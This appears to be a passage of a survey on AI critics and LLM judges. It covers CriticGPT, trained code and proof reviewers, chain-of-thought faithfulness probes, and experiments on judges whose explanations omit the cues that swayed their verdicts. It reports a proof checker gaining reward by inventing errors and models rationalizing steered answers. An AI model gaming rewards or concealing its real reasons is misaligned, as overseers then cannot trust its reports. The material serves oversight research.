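CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same code. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' fewer comments, and partly to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries. The test also somewhat favoured the critic, because most of its training data contained the same kind of inserted bug.

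In a second test, on naturally occurring errors in ChatGPT's code, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. But an earlier reviewer had noticed every error in this set, so the result is weak evidence about errors that people usually overlook. Preferences also measure bug-finding less directly than a count of bugs caught, because raters weigh style and thoroughness too.

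On these natural errors, CriticGPT without the search could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT. It had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. So the faults a trained critic reports depend partly on which faults its trainers inserted.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a human rater had called "flawless". Whenever the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the reviewer found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

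These figures don't show that critiques made reviewers four times as likely to find a serious problem, because the 24% covers only answers where the critic had reported something, while the 6% comes from re-rating "flawless" answers without that selection. If the critic had reported a problem in, say, a quarter of the "flawless" answers, 24% of that quarter would be 6% of the total, and the second rater would have found just as many problems without critiques. Reviewers may also have lowered some ratings because the critique persuaded them. Still, the critic seems able to pick out answers worth rechecking, even though about three-quarters of its reports concerned problems that were invented or too minor to lower the rating much.

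One result suggests that a written critique can reveal faults that an immediate verdict misses. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to judge whether code contained an inserted bug, without writing a critique. They took the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong. Their critique-writing models still caught the inserted bug in about 54% of them. This is the reverse of what Saunders and colleagues found with summaries, although here the two kinds of model also had different training.

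Critiques helped less on very hard code. Contractors saw a working and a failing solution to a competition problem, with one critique of each, and had to pick the working one. The critiques made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspect that a single critique was too little effort for solutions that had taken ChatGPT many attempts to produce.

### More faults found, more faults invented

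Longer critiques are more likely to mention a given bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. In one sample, ChatGPT had written a function that should open files only inside a permitted directory. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that the code checked only how the file's path began, so a directory with a similar name would also pass. It also warned that opening the file in read mode "could create unintended vulnerabilities", and McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that it overstated its other objections.

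Raising the bonus for highlights selects longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also invent more. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance between the two would be best for training other models. CriticGPT invented fewer problems than ordinary ChatGPT, but far more than people did.

Contractors also worked from CriticGPT's comments, which they could edit, add to or delete, and they often deleted some. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented problems, though still more than critiques from people working alone. Raters preferred these assisted critiques to unaided human ones in 60% of comparisons, close to the 63% for CriticGPT alone.

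CriticGPT issues no verdict, so these experiments don't show whether a judge that read its critiques would be more accurate. A contractor who spots an invented bug can delete it before anyone acts on it, but when a judge writes its own critique, the invented bug normally stays in the text the judge uses to produce its verdict.

### Comments that start from a quotation

CriticGPT's format suits errors of commission, because the critic can quote the faulty line. An omission has no line of its own, but the critic can attach a comment about it to a nearby line. In another sample, CriticGPT quoted the end of a decryption function and commented that the code never converts the result back into ordinary text. It could similarly quote the migraine summary's sentence about efficacy and add that the liver injuries are missing.

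Still, the method probably finds errors in what an answer says more readily than omissions. This is an inference, because McAleese and colleagues didn't compare the two. The search forces each new comment to start from a passage of the answer, and the bonus counts those passages. Neither prompts the critic to check a source document for facts the answer lacks. A critic could quote every phrase of the migraine summary, find each one accurate, and never notice that the liver injuries are missing.

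Saunders and colleagues used a format that suits omissions better. When they collected quotations along with human critiques, they required critiques about accuracy to quote the summary and critiques about coverage to quote the original passage. A critic trained this way would have to quote the missing fact from the source, which would also make an invented omission easier to catch.

### A code reviewer that makes fewer comments

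OpenAI has since trained a code reviewer for everyday use, as part of its GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max models. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that programmers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They therefore accepted that it would miss some real bugs. They express the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

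Suppose catching a bug saves 120 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment is then worth making if it has at least a 21% chance of being correct. If the problem is minor and catching it saves only 15 minutes, the comment needs an 86% chance. By the same reasoning, a critic should report a possible omission as serious as the liver injuries even when the critic is quite unsure.

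The right balance also depends on who uses the critique. During training, OpenAI runs automated checks on the code its models write, and prefers checks that catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms. These checks can also use extra information about the task that a reviewer of real projects often lacks. Trębacz and colleagues therefore advise against using the same model for training checks and for reviewing real projects.

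A model with more information can find more real problems and raise fewer false alarms. GPT-5 did both when it could access the whole code repository and run the code, compared with when it saw only the proposed change. Training it specifically for code review improved the results further. More reasoning mainly reduced false alarms, because even a small reasoning budget was enough to catch a large share of the known serious bugs.

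The reviewer comments on 36% of the code changes that OpenAI's Codex agent writes entirely by itself. Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. These figures suggest that many comments are useful, but an author can change code in response to a mistaken comment, and they don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may come to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

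### Checking that the reported faults exist

A critic can reach the right verdict for an invented reason. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check mathematical proofs. It lists any problems, then gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, so it is both a trained critic and a critique-first judge. At first, its reward depended on the format of its output and how close its score was to an expert's. If an expert gave a proof 0 for an error in the fourth step, the model could report a non-existent error in the second step, also give 0, and receive the full reward.

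To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained another model to check whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. They multiplied the reward by this model's rating, so inventing problems lowered the reward even when the score was right. The critiques apparently became more truthful, with their average quality rising from 0.85 to 0.96, but the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The checking model also measured the quality, so some of the rise may reflect critiques that fit the model's biases.

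Shao and colleagues also used the two models together to label new proofs. The critic examined each proof many times, and the checking model assessed every analysis that reported a problem. A proof received a low score only if enough of the analyses giving it that score passed the check. Repeated attempts made the critic more likely to catch a real error, and the check removed invented ones, much as the contractors did with CriticGPT's comments. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

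*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a finer-grained reward for proof checkers. The reward is 1 for exactly matching the error an expert identified, 0.75 for a basic match, 0.5 for a poor one, and 0 if the checker is wrong about whether the proof is correct.

### Critics rewarded for better revisions

Another approach is to judge a critique by the revision it leads to. One model writes an answer, the critic criticises it, and the first model revises it. The critic receives a reward if the revision is good.

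Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, did this for programming, where automatic tests show whether the revised program works. Their critic writes an analysis and suggestions, followed by a verdict of correct or incorrect. They first trained it to imitate critiques that a model had written with access to the test results, and then used reinforcement learning. On CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems, the writer solved 7.88% of problems before any revision. After one round of criticism, the results were as follows, in per cent of all problems:

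| Critic | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken | Correct after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as the writer, no critic training | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Imitation training only | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 |

The numbers in the third column are small because only 7.88% of the programs were correct to begin with. When the critic had only imitation training, the writer broke more than a third of those correct programs (3.03% of all programs). With the fully trained critic, it broke about a ninth. After three rounds with that critic, 15.15% of all programs were correct.

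Rewarding critics only for the writer's revisions can also cause problems. In *Critique-RL* (2025), Xi, Huang and colleagues trained critics on mathematics problems. When any correct revision earned the reward, the critics became too cautious and encouraged the writer to keep its answers, including wrong ones. They became too aggressive when fixing a wrong answer earned more than preserving a right one, and the writer more often changed correct answers to wrong ones.

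Xi and colleagues therefore trained the critic first to judge whether the original answer was correct, and then added the reward for revisions. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a critic based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged 85.2% of answers correctly, compared with 71.4% under Xie and colleagues' method. The writer's answers were correct 45.7% of the time without a critic, 53.9% after revision with Xie and colleagues' critic, and 58.4% after revision with the new one.

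Open-ended writing has no tests or answer key, so *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) describes a reward based on how the revisions compare with the original in preference judgments. But a model may improve its text on a second attempt regardless of the critique. For this reason, the method in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful as guidance.

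*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the improvement in revised drafts came from the critique. The same model revised the same drafts under four conditions. On WritingBench, which is scored out of 100, revision added 0.97 points with no critique, 1.01 with a generic one, 0.55 with a critique of a different draft, and 2.78 with the critique meant for that draft. About a third of the 2.78-point gain would have come from revising without any critique, and the rest depended on the critique's comments on the draft.

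A judge set the critic's reward after reading the draft, critique and revision together. It assessed whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the writer acted on it, and whether that aspect of the text improved. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained this way led to larger gains than a 120-billion-parameter critic without this training (2.78 points against 1.49).

Kim and colleagues also found that a critique can look better without being more useful. A judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but the same writer's revisions hardly improved on average. This is a reason to be cautious about CriticGPT's 63%, which measures how much people liked its critiques.

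One of their tests measured omissions. They trained a writer model to prefer revisions made in response to critiques, then checked its research reports against lists of key points that the reports should contain. The reports' coverage of these points rose from 71.9% to 75.2%, and to 76.1% when they trained the critic and the writer in alternation. This suggests that criticism can teach a writer to leave out less, but they didn't record whether the critiques had named the missing points.

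## Is the critique the cause of the verdict or a justification of it?

Calling the judge's critique of the migraine summary a rationalization for its score of 9 out of 10 could mean three things. The judge may already have been likely to give a 9 before it wrote the critique. The critique may not have affected the score. Or something the critique doesn't mention, such as the famous hospital's name, may have produced the score. Each of these can be true without the others, so they need different evidence.

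To show that a verdict was predictable, we need a measurement from before the critique begins, such as the verdict the judge gives without writing anything first, or a reading of its internal activations at that point. To show that the critique made no difference, we have to change only the critique and find that the verdict stays the same. To show that the critique omits a cause of the verdict, we have to change the suspected cause and find that the verdict changes but the critique doesn't mention that cause.

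A verdict that can be predicted from the summary alone may still depend on the critique. For example, a judge might always notice when a summary leaves out the liver injuries, always write this down, and always fail the summary because it has written it down. The verdict would depend entirely on the critique, but anyone who knew how the judge behaves could predict both from the summary.

A critique can cause a verdict while hiding what shaped the critique itself. If a hospital's name leads the judge to write only praise, and that praise leads to a 9, the critique produced the score even though it contains no mention of the hospital.

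### Early tests of written reasoning

Research on these questions began with chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested whether models disclose what influences their answers. When models were biased toward particular answers, they often argued for those answers convincingly and never revealed the bias. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) tested whether the reasoning influences the answer. It cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then measured how much the answers got worse. The reasoning sometimes had no influence on larger models' answers.

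*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) points out that a model that ignores its reasoning may be behaving sensibly. If someone plants a mistake in the reasoning for an easy question, the model can follow the mistake to a wrong answer or give the right answer, which it can reach without the reasoning. Most users would want the right answer, but giving it counts as unfaithful on Lanham and colleagues' test.

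### Predicting an answer before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues tested whether a model's answer could be predicted from its activations before it began reasoning. They used five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families and recorded each model's activations at the last token of the prompt. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference between the two averages. This difference is a direction in the model's activation space, and they used it as a probe, predicting the answer to a new question from the position of its activations along that direction.

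The usual measure of a probe is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" question above a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. None of these tasks involved scoring a text or choosing between two, so the results apply to judges only by analogy.

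Cox and colleagues also tested influence, using answers that the models had originally got right. They either replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or had GPT-5 make small edits so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. These are the results for the largest model, Gemma 2 9B:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUC | Answers changed when reasoning was removed | Answers changed when reasoning was made wrong |
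|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Social acceptability | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |

On anachronisms, the probe predicted the answer almost perfectly, and the model rarely needed its reasoning. Yet when the reasoning supported the opposite answer, the model followed it 70% of the time. So a model can already have an answer and still change it when the text in its context supports a different one.

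The probe did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning raised accuracy the most. We would expect this if the model works out the answer while it writes. The probes for the other four models also did worst on logical deduction, with AUCs between 0.69 and 0.78. But reasoning helped each of those models more on some other task, so the pattern is less clear for them.

The 52% for sport probably overstates how much the model depended on its reasoning. The same model was right 77.8% of the time when told to answer directly, so removing the reasoning should have lost at most about a quarter of its correct answers. The rest may be due to the odd format, which puts an ellipsis where an argument would normally go. Each of these percentages also comes from only 50 answers.

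In a further experiment, Cox and colleagues pushed the model's activations toward "yes" or "no" while it wrote. This often reversed the answer, and usually did so far more often than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction. Sometimes the model then invented a premise to fit the new answer. One model, pushed toward calling a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible, wrote that Messi is a basketball player. At other times the model stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

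These outputs look like rationalization, but the intervention continued up to the final answer. It may have changed an early leaning that then shaped the reasoning, or it may only have influenced the choice of the final word. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

They also tried one reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b. The probe was much weaker on every task except anachronisms, and pushing the activations reversed hardly any answers. They suggest that more of such a model's decision happens during its written reasoning. If this holds for other reasoning models, results from small models that don't reason at length will overstate how early a current judge reaches its verdict.

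### Reading the activations of judges

Two studies from late 2026 examined judges' internal signals. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open models on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, in which the worse response looks better on the surface. The models' verdicts agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, worse than guessing. Probes trained on the same models' activations reached 84.6%. Part of that accuracy came from surface features such as length, which largely predicts the right answer on this benchmark. With length and eight other surface features removed, the probes still reached 68.6%.

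So a judge's activations can contain information that its verdict doesn't reflect. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore separate three questions: whether a probe can decode the information, whether changing the activations changes the verdict, and whether the judge used the information to reach its verdict. They answer yes to the first two and leave the third open. The same caution applies to the probes that Cox and colleagues trained, which is why they also needed the pushing experiment.

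Mukherjee and Sitaram also traced part of the bias to a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Switching off these heads in 41 of the judges reduced the preference for one position by 33 to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. But they read the verdicts directly from the output probabilities, with no written critique, so we don't know whether the same heads would also bias a critique.

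Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, reached a similar conclusion without looking at activations. The judges in this study checked claims against evidence and could answer that the evidence conflicted, but they sometimes wrongly picked a side. When Xu asked two of the judges about the same evidence in a fresh conversation, they identified the conflict in about two thirds of these cases, so they could recognise a conflict that their verdicts didn't reflect.

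The other study of internal signals comes closer to critique-first judging, because its judges wrote brief reasoning before the verdict. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested four small open judges on 534 pairs from JudgeBench. When they swapped the order of the two responses, 31% to 50% of the verdicts changed, depending on the judge. They then trained probes to predict from a single order whether the verdict would change. The probes' AUC ranged from 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.85 for Qwen3-8B. A predictor based on the judge's stated confidence, its choice, the probabilities of the two verdicts and the lengths of the responses did worse for every judge.

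Shaik and colleagues recorded the activations after the reasoning, just before the verdict, so their result doesn't prove that judges decide before they write. It does suggest that the brief reasoning left many judgments dependent on the order, and that the judge's stated confidence was a poor guide to which ones. They didn't try to predict from the wording of the reasoning which judgments would change, so an attentive reader might have been able to spot some of them.

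### Judges that change their minds

In the opening-letter experiment by Villuri and colleagues, judges that began with a verdict letter then reasoned to the opposite verdict on 0 to 5.5% of pairs. Besides the two judges mentioned earlier, Phi-3.5-mini did so in 14 of 257 cases and Qwen3-8B in 8 of 285.

The rate of 5.5% may be low because these judges wrote the letter of their choice first, and every later word depended on it. If the same judges had written their critiques first, the critiques might have changed their leanings more often.

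Villuri and colleagues also looked at 924 cases, all from Qwen3 models, where the judge would have opened with something other than a verdict letter, such as the start of an explanation. They compared two ways of getting a verdict. One was to take whichever verdict letter was more probable as the first token, and the other was to let the judge write and take its conclusion.

When the judges had to give a letter before writing a critique, their choice depended on the order of the responses in 829 of the 924 cases, and in 827 of those they picked whichever response came first. After they wrote the critique, the verdict depended on the order in only 439 cases. Writing the critique therefore changed many verdicts and removed much of the preference for the first response. It didn't make the judges noticeably more accurate, though. They were close to chance on these pairs with or without it, perhaps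 because the questions were too hard for them.

Written reasoning can change a judge's verdicts. A small Qwen3 judge's accuracy on mathematics and coding rose by 19 points when its reasoning was switched on, so the reasoning must have changed some of its verdicts. Reasoning may still make no difference for a particular judge on an easy task.

### Cues that the explanation leaves out

Studies of disclosure attach a false label to a text and check whether the judge mentions the label. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations written for lay readers, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. After each pair, the prompt stated who had written each text (a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source) or when it was written (1950 or 2025). They swapped the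 labels within each pair and left the texts unchanged.

GPT-4o chose the first explanation 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950. Swapping the dates lowered this to 42%, a shift of 30 points. Labels naming an expert and an unknown source produced a shift of 18 points. Gemini chose the first story 83% of the time when the labels attributed it to a human and the other to a language model, and 61% when the labels were swapped. Many of the other shifts were only 3 to 7 points, or 3 to 7 pairs out of 100, so the ranking of the weaker labels is uncertain.

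None of the explanations mentioned a label as a reason for the choice. They cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

Marioriyad and colleagues describe their measure as the share of verdicts that flip, but the figures they publish are differences between two selection rates. If 35 of 100 pairs move toward the newer label and 5 move away from it, the difference is 30 points, although 40 verdicts changed. The share of verdicts that flip is therefore at least as large as the reported shift.

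If the date label changed the verdict in 30 pairs out of 100, it made no difference in the other 70, and explanations for those 70 could be accurate without mentioning it. A completely candid judge would therefore have mentioned the date in about 30% of cases, compared with the actual rate of zero.

The follow-up paper has a title that overstates its results. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), Marioriyad, Ghahroodi and colleagues tested six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Some judges mentioned the labels often. Here are some of the larger effects, with shifts in percentage points:

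| Judge | Label | Shift on ELI5 | Mentioned on ELI5 | Shift on stories | Mentioned on stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | New or old | 37 | 0% | 71 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | New or old | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | New or old | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Educated or uneducated | 32 | 3% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated | 51 | 76% | 74 | 13% |

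With factual explanations, Qwen3-235B mentioned the label more often than the shift in its verdicts alone would require. With stories, the label shifted its verdicts about as much or more, but it rarely mentioned the label. This may be because the date of a scientific explanation seems an acceptable reason to give, since old science may be out of date, whereas the date of a story doesn't. How readily a judge mentions a cue may depend on how good a reason the cue would make, as well as on how much it affected the verdict.

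A judge's explanation can also mention a factor that had little effect on its verdict. Qwen3-235B referred to the authors' ethnicity in 46% of its explanations on ELI5, but the ethnicity labels shifted its verdicts by only 3 points. Gender labels had little effect on any judge, and no judge mentioned them.

Both experiments used the verdict-first order, so the reason could not have affected the choice. The prompt also asked why the chosen response was better. A false date doesn't make a response better, so a judge that answered the question as written would talk about the text. These results are therefore good evidence that explanations miss real causes, but they don't measure how often a critique written before the verdict would miss them. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes a broader set of cue tests for judges and methods meant to prevent rationalization.

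### Earlier scores

In a system that revises a text several times, a judge often sees the score from the previous round. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how this affects the next score. They had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 or more meant acceptance. They repeated each condition 100 times at each of four sampling temperatures, for 192,000 attempted evaluations. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision, gave the number of the attempt, and reported an earlier score, which was actually a random number below 3.99.

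Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when the prompt included an earlier score and the attempt number. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.1-8B's barely changed. The share of texts that Claude-4.5-Sonnet accepted fell by 22 percentage points. Because the prompt also gave the attempt number, we can't be sure how much of the fall came from the earlier score. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.0 without the added information and about 4.4 with it. When GPT-4.1 had that information, the first digit of its score was almost always 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9.

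Kapetanovic and colleagues tried telling GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion before scoring. They did this for one summary only, and the effect grew:

| Instruction | Score without earlier rating | Score with earlier rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Analyse each criterion first | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Disregard earlier scores | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

The analysis raised the score when there was no earlier rating, but left it almost unchanged when there was one. If the analysis had reduced the earlier rating's influence on the judge, the two scores would have moved closer together. This is a weak test of critique-first judging, though, because the judge may have written little or no analysis before its score. The standard output format put the score before the rationale, and the extra instruction lengthened the replies by only about 50 tokens.

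In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 sorted real marketing messages into three compliance categories. Its accuracy on 219 messages fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the prompt included a wrong label as the earlier verdict. With step-by-step analysis, the wrong label lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 62.6%. A warning to disregard earlier verdicts worked better here, keeping accuracy at 74.4% with or without the wrong label.

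Using an earlier score may be justified, though. A human reviewer who learned that a colleague had given a text 2 out of 5 might reasonably look harder for faults, and the judges had no information showing that the number was random. The score's influence is a problem because people often treat a second score as independent of the first, and these scores weren't. Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't record whether the rationales mentioned the earlier score, so their experiment is evidence of bias but not of concealment.

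### Detailed critiques and surface features

Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) argue in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* that judges write sophisticated critiques but base their scores on formatting, fluency and a confident tone. In their main example, a model wrote a pitch for a company that would sell after-school tutoring in China. Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9. Both praised its professional presentation, and neither mentioned that China had banned this kind of for-profit tutoring in 2021.

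Song and colleagues then had each judge write out background information on the subject, its own likely biases, and a scoring rubric before it evaluated the text. Claude now mentioned the ban and lowered its score to 6.5. GPT-5.1 gave 3.7. Gemini again gave 9.9 and praised the pitch for turning the policy to its advantage.

Song and colleagues ran this procedure on texts from two models, and the judges agreed less about both sets. For texts by DeepSeek-R1, the average correlation between judges' scores dropped from 0.64 to 0.43. They conclude that the earlier agreement came largely from shared attention to surface features.

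A simpler explanation for much of the drop is that each judge was now using its own rubric. In Song and colleagues' own experiments, agreement fell to about 0.24 when judges wrote their rubrics independently, and giving them the same headings restored much of it. We also can't tell from a fall in agreement which scores were right. Song and colleagues argue that random noise would not have produced the pattern they found, because agreement rose in education and academic writing, where professional standards are well established. That is a fair argument against noise, but it doesn't show what the original scores depended on.

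The tutoring example also isn't clearly a case of rationalization. The judges praised the presentation, and that may well be why they gave high scores. If so, their critiques were honest accounts of shallow judgments. The fault was that neither critique mentioned the ban, which Claude's revised score shows it knew about all along. Asking for relevant knowledge first helped Claude find the problem, which asking it to be more candid about its reasons probably would not have done.

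### When a rationalization is still useful

A judge that reaches its verdict quickly may be right. Experienced editors often know within a few lines that a summary is poor, and then work out how to explain it. If a judge detects the missing liver injuries as it reads, its low score will be predictable before it writes the critique, and the critique will contain the true reason for the score. An early verdict is a problem when it is wrong and the judge uses the critique to defend it. To find out how often this happens, a study would have to take the cases where the judge's immediate verdict is wrong and count how many it corrects after writing the critique.

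A judge's stated reasons can be true even if they leave out a cue that influenced the verdict. Suppose two answers are about equally good, one clearer and the other more complete. A date label may tip the judge toward the clearer one, and the judge will then cite its clarity. The clarity is real and may even have contributed to the choice. The problem is that the same judge would have cited the other answer's completeness if the labels had been swapped. A reader who sees only one critique can check that it is true but can't see that swapping the labels would have reversed the verdict.

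*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues more generally that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Mentioning a hint also doesn't prove that the model relied on it, because the model may repeat it only to reject it. The mentions are also hard to count. When gpt-oss-20b had to identify reasoning that credited a hint with influencing the answer, it agreed with human annotators 80% of the time, but only 36% of the cases it flagged were correct.

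Some judges also do real checking in their written reasoning. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) sorts judges' reasoning into verification, in which the judge does its own work; shortcuts, in which it repeats or defers to someone else's claims; and rationalization, in which it constructs an argument for a wrong verdict. Two Qwen3.5 models used verification in nearly all their correct verdicts. A gpt-oss judge used it when there was no agreement between other models to rely on, but otherwise tended to take shortcuts, even when its verdict was right. Because this classification is based on the text, it can show that a judge wrote out a check but not that the check decided the verdict.

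### Swapping the critique

The cleanest way to test whether a verdict follows from a critique is to keep the input fixed, change the critique, and let the judge continue from there to its verdict. For the migraine summary, we could delete the sentence about the liver injuries from a critique that includes it and see whether the score rises, or add it to a critique that lacks it and see whether the score falls. If neither edit changes the score, the sentence had no influence on it.

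The same method can trace the effect of a cue. Suppose that we collect critiques from a judge that saw the hospital's name and from one that didn't, and then pair each kind of critique with each version of the prompt. The average scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Critique written without seeing the name | Critique written after seeing the name |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the name | 5 | 8 |
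| Prompt with the name | 6 | 9 |

Adding the name raises the score from 5 to 9. When the name is left out of the prompt but the judge is given the critique written when the name was present, the score rises from 5 to 8. So 3 of the 4 points come through the critique, and the other comes directly from the name. The critique is the main cause of the inflated score, even if it never mentions the hospital. If the score had been 5 without the name and 9 with it, regardless of which critique was used, the critique would have been purely a justification.

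These two cases call for different remedies. When most of the bias comes through the critique, hiding the name from the judge only during scoring would do little good, because the critique is already biased. When the critique has no effect, improving it won't improve the score.

An edited critique should not state the verdict, or the judge may copy it. It should match the original in length and tone, since a harsher tone could lower the score by itself. A reworded critique with the same content makes a useful control, because the score should stay about the same.

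Another version needs no editing. A judge that doesn't think before its output computes its verdict only from the prompt and the critique. If we run it many times on the same prompt, the critiques differ only by chance, so any consistent difference in the scores that follow must come from the critiques. Anyone who samples several critiques has already run this randomized experiment. We can't tell from it which sentence made the difference, because critiques that mention the injuries may also be harsher in other ways. The method also fails for reasoning models, whose hidden thinking can shape both the critique and the verdict.

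A planted critique can change a verdict even when the judge's own critique has little effect on it. On anachronisms, Gemma 2 9B kept 98% of its answers when its reasoning was removed, but abandoned 70% of them when the reasoning was replaced with an argument for the other side. The model seldom needed its own reasoning to reach its answer, though opposing reasoning easily swayed it. The second result alone would have wrongly suggested that the model depended on its reasoning. A good study of judges would therefore remove critiques as well as replace them.

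None of the experiments on judges described here swapped critiques in this way and measured the verdict. In Kim and colleagues' study of critics, a writer received a critique of a different draft, but the outcome measured was the quality of the revision. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) kept the question the same and inserted text at the start of a model's thinking, which affected the answers. The models didn't acknowledge this when asked, but they were answering questions rather than judging texts.

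The closest test on a judging task changed the input instead of the critique. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) looked at models that decide whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers edited the patient's record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, and asked again. The most responsive model changed its decision in only 65.0% of cases, and another did so in 48.9%. If the stated reasons had been the whole explanation, nearly every decision should have changed. Faulty edits may explain some of the unchanged decisions, though another language model had checked the edits, but many of the rejections probably rested on something the model hadn't listed.

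Anyone can test whether an omission explains a judge's low score by correcting the omission and asking for a new score. Suppose the judge gives a migraine summary 3 out of 10 for leaving out liver injuries. If the score stays at 3 after the injuries are added, their omission was not the reason for it, or not the only one.

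## Does recording evidence before comparing answers prevent rationalization?

An evidence lock makes a judge collect evidence before stating a preference. The judge writes notes on each text, supported by quoted passages. The system then freezes the notes, and the judge scores the texts from the notes alone. The lock is meant to stop the judge from choosing reasons to fit a verdict. This may have happened when Marioriyad and colleagues attached false author labels to texts, and many of the explanations never mentioned the labels.

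Forensic laboratories use a similar procedure with human examiners. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, and an official inquiry found that circular reasoning had played a part. An examiner who has studied a suspect's print may start to see its features in a smudged print from the scene. *Biased and Biasing*, a review of bias in forensic work, describes a remedy called linear sequential unmasking. As *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains, examiners record the distinctive features of the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's. They may make limited revisions to the record afterwards, and they document any changes.

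The examiner can't see the suspect's print while writing the record, but can still look at the crime-scene print when comparing the two prints. Two recent tests of evidence locks on language models each left out one of these features.

### The migraine summaries under a lock

Suppose a judge compares the original migraine summary with the fuller one that includes the liver injuries. It reads the trial report and both summaries, then writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Under completeness, it notes that the original leaves out the liver injuries and quotes the report's sentence about them. The judge then scores each criterion from 0 to 5, using only its notes. The original gets 2 for completeness and 5 for each of the other criteria, for a total of 17. The fuller summary wins with 20.

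Now suppose the judge leaves the injuries out of its notes. For both summaries, it notes under completeness that the text gives the size and length of the trial and the results for drug and placebo, with a quotation for each point. All the notes and quotations are accurate, and both summaries score 20. If the judge then takes a point off the fuller summary for its length, the worse summary wins.

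An ordinary critique-first judge draws its verdict from p(v | x, c), where x is everything in the prompt and c is the critique. Under a strict lock, the judge draws its verdict from p(v | c), where c is the frozen notes. A famous hospital's name is part of x, so it can no longer affect the score directly. But the liver injuries are also part of x, so they can't affect the score either unless the notes mention them.

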